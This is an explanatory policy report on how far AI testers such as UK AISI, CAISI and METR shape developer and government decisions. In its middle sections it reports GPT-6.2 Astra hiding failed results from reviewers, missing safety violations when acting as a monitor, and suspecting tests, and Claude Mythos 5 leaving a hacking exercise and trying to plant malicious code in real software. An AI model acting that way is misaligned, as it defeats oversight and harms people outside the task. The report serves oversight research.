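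Access also depends on who holds office. Susie Wiles coordinated the administration's AI policy for eight months and then left, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. Staff who had earned her trust in that time would have had to start again with someone else.

### Whether a law would protect the experts

Obernolte's bill would establish CAISI in law, and Transformer expects this to shield it from political interference and help it attract staff. Congress also established the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) by statute, in 1972, to advise its members on science and technology, but the office lasted just over twenty years. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. OTA produced about 750 reports, which usually set out several options without recommending one.

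In the 1980s, for instance, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) angered supporters of President Reagan's missile defence programme by doubting that it could work. Republicans, who had promised to cut spending, won both houses of Congress in 1994 and argued that other bodies could do OTA's work. Critics also complained that its reports took too long. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995, when it cost about $22 million a year, but never repealed the law that created it.

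Like OTA, CAISI could end up with a secure place in law and no money. A statute would probably make it harder for a president to quietly abolish the office or reassign its duties, but it would offer less protection if Congress wanted to save $20 million. Many members of Congress found OTA's reports useful, but few stood to lose much when it closed. CAISI might be safer if other parts of government needed it to do their jobs, for example if a law required agencies to get its test results before buying or blocking a frontier model.

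### AISI's letter and the Manchester Compact

On 29 November 2026 the directors of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a warning, published as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they called themselves "highly uncertain". They knew of no way to ensure that a model always acts as its developers intend, and saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems.

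The directors' main concern was that AI is doing more and more of the work of building AI, which they argued could speed up development while making it harder for people to monitor the systems doing the work. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AI led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. It also reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares. According to *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026), the directors also cited AISI's evidence that AI's hacking abilities are growing faster and faster.

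Faisal also describes AISI's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which suggests that developers can't simply hand the monitoring to another AI. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it reviewed transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. That rose to 51% when it could see the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. In 85% of runs it suspected it was being tested, so it may behave differently outside the tests.

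AISI could measure hacking ability and test Astra for itself, but the figures on automated research came from the companies. A government office can't easily see how much of the companies' work AI is doing. But its staff can judge whether the figures are plausible and explain to a prime minister why they matter, which is a large part of a technical adviser's job.

Burnham spoke to the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions prime ministers, the day after the date on the letter. He read out the directors' main conclusion, including their uncertainty, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He also proposed a "Manchester Compact", an agreement he hopes to reach while Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists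 four guardrails for it:

- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham said he would chair a new cabinet committee on AI and offer AISI's expertise to other countries. AISI is to publish details of possible international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

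AISI's advice clearly reached the prime minister, but it is much harder to show that it changed what he did, because AI company heads and a recent cyberattack could also have persuaded him to act. His office credits his conversations with both AISI and the company heads. He spoke to Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis on 28 November, the day before the date on the letter. The previous week, a cyberattack had forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline, and Burnham said there was evidence that AI had assisted it.

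Burnham probably didn't plan the whole announcement in response to the AISI directors' letter, because governments seldom design a cabinet committee and a G20 proposal in one day. He asked AISI to publish the letter, but that doesn't show it changed his mind, since a prime minister who had already decided would have wanted it published too. But the directors had probably been giving similar advice for some time, and the letter may only have put it on the record. Burnham's account of self-improving AI closely follows theirs, which is good evidence that AISI helped him explain his policy and weaker evidence that it caused the policy.

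So far, the policy doesn't bind any developer. Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered to help them with independent testing. The cyber security bill he promised to pass covers essential services, data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT. It doesn't regulate how developers train or release their models. Burnham won't host the G20 summit until November 2027, and he acknowledged that the world couldn't wait that long.

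AISI's standing at home also gives it little influence over foreign companies or governments. In September, for example, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI would lose early access to new American models. AISI also belongs to a ministry, so a future prime minister with less interest in AI could sideline it, much as the White House sidelined CAISI.

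### What would show that expertise changes decisions

Ministers often agree with their experts for reasons unrelated to the experts' advice, so cases where the technical findings conflicted with the politics would be more informative. Suppose American testers found a dangerous ability in a model from a company the White House favoured, and the government held the model back. Or suppose the testers cleared a model from a company the White House disliked, and the government allowed its release. Either case would be much better evidence that the government acts on technical findings than speeches praising the testers.

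In June 2026, the government treated models from Anthropic and OpenAI differently. If CAISI had published comparable results for all of these models, outsiders could have seen whether the more dangerous ones received stricter treatment. They would still have had to allow for other differences, such as each company's safeguards and release plans.

It would also help if AISI and CAISI kept a dated record of their advice before each major decision and published it a year later, without the dangerous details. Researchers could then count how often ministers followed the advice. Experts can learn to recommend whatever their superiors already want, so researchers would also need to see the ministers' earlier drafts. A draft that changed after a test result came in would be stronger evidence that ministers act on what they learn than a high rate of agreement.

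Britain could produce some of this evidence soon. If AISI's proposed standards include a check that developers resist, the G20 may adopt it, weaken it or leave it out. The new cabinet committee could also publicly explain its reasons when it rejects AISI's advice. A harder test would come if AISI told Burnham that voluntary cooperation had stopped working and that Britain needed the AI bill he has been putting off.

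## Do developers open their models and fix what is found without a legal duty?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 advanced models by the end of 2025, although no law obliged any company to submit one. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, attributed this to the quality of the tests, but he was AISI's director at the time and had an interest in judging them favourably. His total doesn't separate the models AISI tested before release from those it tested afterwards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere have also signed memorandums with the British government that commit them to working with AISI, but such documents normally record intentions and create no legal duty.

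### What the testers found and the companies fixed

Most of the flaws that AISI has reported are ways round a model's safeguards. It found dozens while working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological misuse, including new "universal jailbreaks", which make a model answer many kinds of dangerous request. With Anthropic, it also studied how a small amount of corrupted training data can plant hidden behaviour in a model. An exercise on AI agents with the security company Gray Swan identified 62,000 vulnerabilities. That figure probably counts successful attacks, many of which would have exploited the same weakness, so it is a poor guide to how many flaws the developers needed to fix.

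OpenAI and Anthropic confirm that they fixed some of what the testers found. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI says AISI gave it more than a dozen detailed reports on safeguards against biological misuse. Some led OpenAI to change its products, and others led it to retrain the software that screens conversations. CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, though the product was already on sale by then. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a more extensive fix at Anthropic. Testers had found a way to hide harmful conversations from the company's detectors, and Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of just blocking that method.

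A company has good commercial reasons to make repairs like these. A flaw that lets a stranger take over a customer's computer is bad for business, and a day of engineering is a very small burden. Delaying a launch because of something AISI found would be more impressive, but neither company describes doing so. The public accounts also rarely give dates, so outsiders can't count how many fixes came before a release and how many came after.

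### What testers don't get to see

Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing at this stage misses much of the danger. Developers often use a new model internally long before they sell it, and a misaligned model could do its worst damage in that period, for example by corrupting its successor. Safety also depends on the company's own procedures, such as whether it monitors the model everywhere it runs, which testers cannot learn by questioning the model. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently.

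Apollo thinks testing the final version could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator when it wrote this, so it stood to gain from this conclusion. But AISI's experience supports Apollo's view, since developers don't tell AISI how they train their leading models, and GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in most of AISI's runs.

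Developers sometimes give UK AISI more access than the public gets. Anthropic let it test Claude Mythos 5 without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic's general-release models carry. In July 2026, AISI set the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network and left the internet connected, its normal practice at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into software maintained by someone unconnected with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

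AISI published an account of the incident on 4 August, although the incident embarrassed both the institute and Anthropic, and it has since tightened its test environments. Its researchers then recreated the situation in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often used flawed reasoning to conclude that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. Models from other developers behaved similarly. The researchers want evaluators to count such behaviour as evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning treats the situation as a simulation.

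This is probably the most useful thing AISI has published about a single named model, and it depended on Anthropic sharing a version that was easier to misuse. It also gives a cautious developer a defensible reason to share less next time, because a powerful model without safeguards can do damage from a government's computers as well as a company's.

### September and October 2026

Four weeks after AISI's account of the incident, Anthropic released a new model without submitting it to AISI. The main events ran as follows:

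- On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. It had let American organisations test the model but not AISI, as Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported from the Financial Times. AISI tested OpenAI's Astra the same week.
- On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, though neither company had confirmed that it was withholding anything.
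- On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them.
- On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the White House had dropped the request.

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic had never before bypassed the institute when releasing a model. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the decision to the White House, but the model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the White House's request. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) relates that an official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Washington may therefore have asked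 Anthropic privately before September, which would reconcile Butcher's account with the timing. Anthropic also had particular reason to be careful after the export ban in June.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to explain, since it gave AISI its most advanced model in the same week that Anthropic held one back. OpenAI may not have received the request yet, or it may have been less worried about offending the administration. None of the reports offers evidence that Anthropic was punishing AISI for its account of the July incident, though the timing might suggest it. Anthropic and AISI also published their studies of the incident on the same day in October.

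Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the suspension lasted 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. But the Telegraph's report came 40 days after the launch of Mythos 5.1, so AISI went much longer than 17 days without access to at least one important model. A new model gets most of its first users in that time, and a test that finishes afterwards can't prevent the early harm.

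AISI thus depends on the goodwill of the companies and of the US government. The White House gave a reasonable explanation for the hold, saying it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before sharing the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, got the decision reversed by lobbying privately, as Butcher reports from the Telegraph. A British law could require companies to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but it couldn't make the US government allow the model's export. A developer with conflicting orders would probably obey the US government, because it can block the developer's exports.

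That power also makes it hard to judge how freely developers cooperate with American testers. In June, President Trump signed an order that allowed the government to vet models for up to 30 days before release and described participation as voluntary. Two weeks after the ban on Anthropic's models, OpenAI restricted GPT-5.6 Sol to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said it didn't want this sort of process to become "the long-term default", but it complied. It may not have felt free to refuse a voluntary review after seeing its main rival lose two products.

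Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to prepare for the next suspension by relying less on early access. Several other national institutes already use AISI's free testing software, Inspect, and AISI could help set standards for British firms that test AI for critical services. It could also research ways to identify AI agents and trace what they do. AISI could do all of this without the US government's permission, but it would still need early access to warn ministers about a model before its release.

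### METR's review of Anthropic

Non-profit evaluators lack government backing, so they depend even more on a developer's consent. METR has done more of this work in public than most. In February and March 2026, it ran a pilot assessment of whether AI agents inside a company could start operating without authorisation. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it marks, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions.

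METR has also reviewed Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own models. In October it published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which deals with misalignment in settings where it could lead to catastrophe. Anthropic's report covers its models as of 15 July and rates the risk as low. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They did not have the broader access that Anthropic later gave METR.

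The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. If they are right, there will be less reason for reassurance as models become more capable. The review doesn't cover Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, which Anthropic launched before the review came out.

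The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Only an outsider with access could have told readers that the public report made the monitoring look better than it was. Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut any part of it, but it did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing the company's comments and kept its conclusions.

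An earlier review, published in May, was harsher about the evidence. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. The argument drew on a survey of how staff used the models. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions were badly framed, and it found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response. Such a correction would be a real result, though a much smaller burden for a company than delaying a model.

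METR published two more pieces on 5 November, after Anthropic had given it far more information. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk was low in July, but finds it plausible that the models had by then crossed an early warning threshold. Such a threshold is meant to make a company act before the risk is high, so a dispute about whether a model has crossed it may matter more than agreement about the current risk. The other piece, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research.

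| METR's work | What METR saw | What Anthropic could remove | What it did remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | the internal risk report | anything, or the whole review | nothing |
| Automated research review, 5 November | a private version of the report and extensive other data | non-public information | some material, which METR describes in general terms where it mattered |
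| Research acceleration assessment, 5 November | extensive non-public data | non-public information | most of the evidence METR found most informative |

METR learned more in November, but the public could check less of what it learned. Anthropic told METR that it cut parts of the acceleration assessment to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That is a fair reason, since publishing the details might make a race worse, but it could apply to almost anything interesting about how a company builds AI. METR was free to state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. It added that much of the hidden evidence could be interpreted in more than one way, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might disagree.

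Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach, thinks evaluators should ask for less trust of this kind. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there is not yet a settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, so a verdict is worth little without the evidence behind it. Published evidence lets rival developers copy one another's safety methods and lets outside scientists join the debate. It also makes lenient evaluators easier to spot. The misalignment review, which was based on more limited access, met this standard better than the acceleration assessment did.

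### Evaluators inside the companies

METR gained its wider access when it began supplying the embedded evaluators that Dario Amodei had promised in his September essay. These evaluators can observe a model during development, talk to staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun this work. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can no longer veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still require them to remove some sensitive information.

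Giving outside evaluators access may improve a company's own searches for incidents. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests. A testing partner had connected the models to the internet by mistake, although their instructions described a simulation without internet access. Anthropic had found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluator, its staff noticed a batch that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

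Outsiders who have read the transcripts can also challenge how a company explains them. Anthropic wrote to Congress that incidents of this sort were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals, then retreated from the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that includes this episode. Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the episode better.

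In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects, as Karpf does, that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. METR also has only about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. METR refuses cash from developers but accepts free use of their models, and it acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to people who work at AI companies. Gyges wants Anthropic to at least sign a contract giving a proper auditor enforceable powers.

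In its published reviews, METR called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate and suggested that its models had crossed a warning threshold, which it is unlikely to have done if it only wanted to please the company. But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion, that the risk was low, in May, October and November. It may well have been right each time, but nobody has yet seen what happens when METR concludes that the risk is high. METR is also short of staff. The six people at Anthropic make up about a sixth of METR, and other developers want its help too.

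Anthropic is also using SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this work over five years. That could solve the staffing problem, but it would make independence harder to judge. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they examine. It also admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay for them.

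OpenAI has gone less far. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) approves of the choices and stresses that nobody forced OpenAI to make them. But he finds that the agreements don't meet Altman's promise. OpenAI instead presented them as a way to meet a different set of pledges, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

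### The White House Accord and an earlier set of pledges

Leading AI companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026 that included a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. The pledge had no public timetable until 3 December, when the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

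Companies chose whether to sign the accord, and one that misses the December deadline will break its commitment but not the law. The Straits Times reported in October that Trump's AI task force had said developers must report security incidents, but the accord's commitments remain voluntary. The administration could still act against a company that ignored them, as June's export bans showed. But such action depends on the president's mood and could just as easily target a company that had kept its promises.

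Companies are also due to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards arrive, so the first auditors may have to agree with their clients on what to examine. A company that wanted an easy audit could choose a narrow scope, and even a good auditor can't report on training records that the contract doesn't let them see.

Companies' record on earlier promises gives some idea of what to expect. In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, which included outside testing of models, protection of model weights against theft, and a way for outsiders to report flaws. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple signed in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, 2025) grades all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed scoring scheme based on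 the commitments.

The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The companies did especially badly on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Those figures imply that the other five averaged a little over 50%.

These scores measure only what companies disclose. A company with excellent security might say little about it to avoid helping thieves, and would then score zero. The low figure for model weights therefore doesn't prove that most companies left them unprotected. But outsiders couldn't tell a secretive company from a careless one, and Wang and colleagues concluded that companies should disclose how they keep their commitments, in a form that others can verify. The auditors that the accord requires could help if they are allowed to publish what they find.

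Voluntary commitments seem to have produced decent disclosure from a company that was already under heavy public scrutiny, but much less from some of the others. This difference matters because, in a race, the least careful developer may do the most damage and is also the least likely to follow a voluntary scheme.

### When a finding would delay a release

So far, the repairs companies have described publicly were mostly ones they would want to make anyway, and answering METR's criticisms has required better evidence but not a later launch. Delaying a launch would be a much harder test of whether companies will fix problems without a legal duty. Anthropic's revenue is about $185 million a day. If a new model accounted for a tenth of that, holding it back for a month would postpone or lose about $555 million in sales, and Anthropic might permanently lose some customers to a rival.

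The best evidence would be a case in which a tester found a serious problem shortly before a planned launch, the developer delayed the launch until it had fixed the problem, and the same tester then received the next model on equally good terms. The terms of later access matter because a developer can punish a tester without admitting it, by sending the next model a few days later or supplying only the version with safeguards on.

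AISI could collect this evidence without a new law. For each model, it could record when it received access, which version it got, when it reported any serious problem and when the company released the model, then publish the dates once the details were no longer dangerous. It could also announce every major release that it had no chance to test. The public learned about Mythos 5.1 from the Financial Times in September. An announcement from AISI on launch day would have taken almost no effort, and it would have made it a little more embarrassing for a company to refuse access next time.

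Contracts with embedded evaluators could do something similar. They could require a company to give several months' notice before ending an evaluator's access, and to let the evaluator publish its own account of why it was leaving. A developer could still remove a critic, but it couldn't do so quietly or in the week before a launch.

A real test may come in January 2027, when Anthropic must decide whether to begin training its next model or extend the delay it has already announced. By then, METR's staff may know enough to form their own view. If they and Amodei agree, the decision will reveal little about who has influence. It would be more informative if Amodei thought the company was ready, METR thought it wasn't, and METR could say so publicly without its staff losing their desks at Anthropic.

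## Do published test results make companies compete on safety?

A developer loses no customers over a flaw that AISI reports privately, but if the flaw is made public, buyers may switch to a safer rival. In the hypothetical market described earlier, a company gained 2 units by hurrying. A public rating would make care the better choice there if it moved more than 2 units of business from a hurried company to a careful one.

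Amodei calls this kind of competition a "Race to the Top". A company shows by example that a safety practice is possible, and "market-like forces" then push other companies to adopt it. He stresses that the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. When such a candidate accepts a job, Amodei asks them to mention that practice to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect from customers and the press.

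This is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and a researcher may care about harm to strangers even if a paying customer doesn't. But Amodei has a stake in the claim, because he uses the race to the top to justify Anthropic building frontier models at all. He doesn't name a practice or a company that copied one, and the candidates were passing on a message at his request. A rival can also be interested in a practice without adopting it. OpenAI promised to match Anthropic's offer to embedded evaluators in the same month Anthropic made it, as Amodei would predict, but has not yet matched it in full.

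### Face recognition

The best evidence about AI products comes from software that analyses faces. In February 2018 the Gender Shades researchers published test results naming Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. The companies' software was nearly always right about the gender of lighter-skinned men but made many mistakes with darker-skinned women. The researchers had sent the companies their findings seven weeks before publication.

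All three companies soon released new versions, and researchers repeated the test in August 2018. The gap in error rates between the best-served and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 at Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 at Megvii and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study hadn't covered, had gaps of 31.4 and 22.5 points.

Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. But Microsoft and IBM both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their updates, and Amazon's later results also suggest that publication had an effect. Amazon performed worst in the 2018 retest and released a new version after those results came out. *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020) tested Amazon again in October 2019, using photographs of 80 celebrities, and found a gap of half a point. Clarifai, which nobody had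 publicly audited on this task, had a gap of 19.1 points. The 2018 and 2019 tests used different photographs, so Amazon's figures aren't strictly comparable.

Raji and colleagues also had the software guess the celebrities' ages, which the earlier audits hadn't done. On this task, Microsoft and Amazon had gaps of more than 29 points, while Clarifai's was only 11. Age is harder to judge than gender, which may partly explain the gaps. The researchers suggest that public audits may give companies a reason to fix only the audited task.

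Companies can also choose a flattering way to measure themselves. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, while the outside researchers found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers with a confidence score of at least 99%.

NIST's face recognition tests are much larger but are weaker evidence of the effect of publishing. The 2019 study covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, according to NIST. The fairest were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*), so a buyer didn't have to give up accuracy to get fairness. NIST has kept publishing comparisons, and its *FRTE Demographics* shows how each algorithm's errors vary by age, sex and race.

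The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites NIST's finding that the face recognition software it tested in 2018 was at least 20 times more accurate than in 2014. However, this improvement came before the 2019 study, and NIST attributes it mainly to better handling of poor images. Developers were also switching to neural networks in those years, and there was no comparable group of companies whose results stayed private.

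Not every buyer reacted. US Customs and Border Protection defended its use of facial recognition after the 2019 study and described its steps to make the technology reliable, according to HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology*. The agency buys the software, but travellers suffer if the software makes a mistake.

### Crash ratings and accident reports

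The US government has published crash-test results for new cars since the late 1970s. In 1994 Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which runs the tests, compared the scores with deaths in real head-on collisions. A driver wearing a seat belt was 20% to 25% less likely to die in a car with a good score than in one of similar weight with a poor score. As scores improved between the 1979 and 1991 model years, the risk of death in such collisions also fell by about 20% to 25%.

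Those figures are good evidence that the test measures something real, but weaker evidence that publishing the results made cars safer, because carmakers were also responding to regulations, lawsuits and better technology.

In 1997 the new European testing programme, Euro NCAP, gave the Rover 100 one star out of four for protecting adults. Sales fell sharply and Rover stopped making the car within a year, though its basic design dated from 1980 and it was already near the end of its life. A few months after the Rover's rating, a Volvo earned four stars, which carmakers had complained no car could do.

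Carmakers have also designed cars for the test. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began crashing cars into a barrier at the driver's front corner. By 2016 many models did well. The institute then ran the test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had its top rating, and only one would have earned that rating on that side. General progress in engineering can't explain the difference between two sides of the same car. The institute responded by rating the passenger's side too.

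The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents, publishes the causes and recommends changes. It cannot order anyone to make those changes and doesn't rank companies, so its influence depends on publicity and persuasion. By the board's own count, the recipients of its recommendations take acceptable action on about four in five. That rate is high, but publicity and persuasion may not fully explain it. The board may favour recommendations it expects people to accept, and regulators can turn some of them into binding rules. The transportation secretary must also reply in writing within 90 days to any recommendation made to the department.

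Expensive recommendations have fared worse. After a collision in Connecticut in 1969, the board called for equipment that would automatically stop a train before a crash. Most railways didn't install it. Congress required it on many lines in 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. The equipment cost billions of dollars, and freight customers had little reason to prefer a railway that had it.

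### Where frontier AI differs from cars

A family choosing a car can compare crash-test star ratings for similar models, and its members will be inside the car if it crashes. The carmaker can't easily earn a high rating without making at least the tested part of the car safer. Frontier AI meets these conditions only in some cases.

Comparable scores are hard to get because results vary with token budgets and other test conditions, and developers choose which of their own results to publish. In 2026 CAISI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's figures showed it to be about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found it level with one released eight months earlier. CAISI had chosen its tests in advance and included some that aren't public. DeepSeek's figures were for capability, but a developer could make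 its safety results look better in the same way.

Businesses and governments buy AI in bulk and can afford staff to read technical reports, so they can make use of good comparisons. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support testing when federal agencies obtain AI through the government service USAi. If agencies turned down models with poor results, a low published score would cost the developer money.

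Buyers will probably care more about safety failures that hurt them. A business suffers if its AI agent fakes a task, or if a criminal hijacks the agent and steals the company's passwords. It has much less to lose if a stranger uses the same model to make a biological weapon. Ratings could therefore protect customers better while doing little for everyone else. They could even put other people at greater risk if a developer moved its safety engineers from weapons safeguards to problems that affect sales. Pressure from recruits and journalists may counteract this, since Gender Shades got companies to fix errors that mostly hurt people who weren't their customers. But those fixes were cheap and improved the products, unlike delaying a launch.

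AI tests may also be easier to pass without real improvement. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that made its diesel cars recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it, but an AI model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in most of AISI's runs, so a good score might partly reflect the model behaving better because it suspected a test.

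### The AI Safety Index

Several organisations publish comparisons of AI companies or their models. The broadest is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose fourth edition appeared in July. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The index uses the US grade-point scale, which runs from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

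| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The grades differ enough for a buyer or job candidate to use them, but small changes in grade mean little. OpenAI missed another C+ by 0.02 points. The institute had added two indicators since the winter, on safety incidents and military use, and each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator. The overall grade also combines things that matter to different people. Watermarking of AI images counts toward it, for example, but tells a bank little about how to avoid hijacked agents. On plans for avoiding a catastrophe from much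 more powerful AI, no company got better than a D+.

Some companies seem to care about the index. Five of the nine answered the institute's questionnaire, and they are the five with the highest scores. But answering counts towards the grade, and companies with more good practices to report may be more willing to answer.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework. Competition for better grades may have prompted Meta to publish it, but new American and European laws are at least as likely an explanation. The Future of Life Institute notes that Meta and four other developers published or updated fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached. xAI fell from fourth place to seventh.

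The index's reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped their most demanding pledges, which were to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits. Some of the companies cited competitors as a reason. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. Anthropic kept first place after its retreat because the index ranks companies against each other, which gives the leader little reason to improve if its rivals don't.

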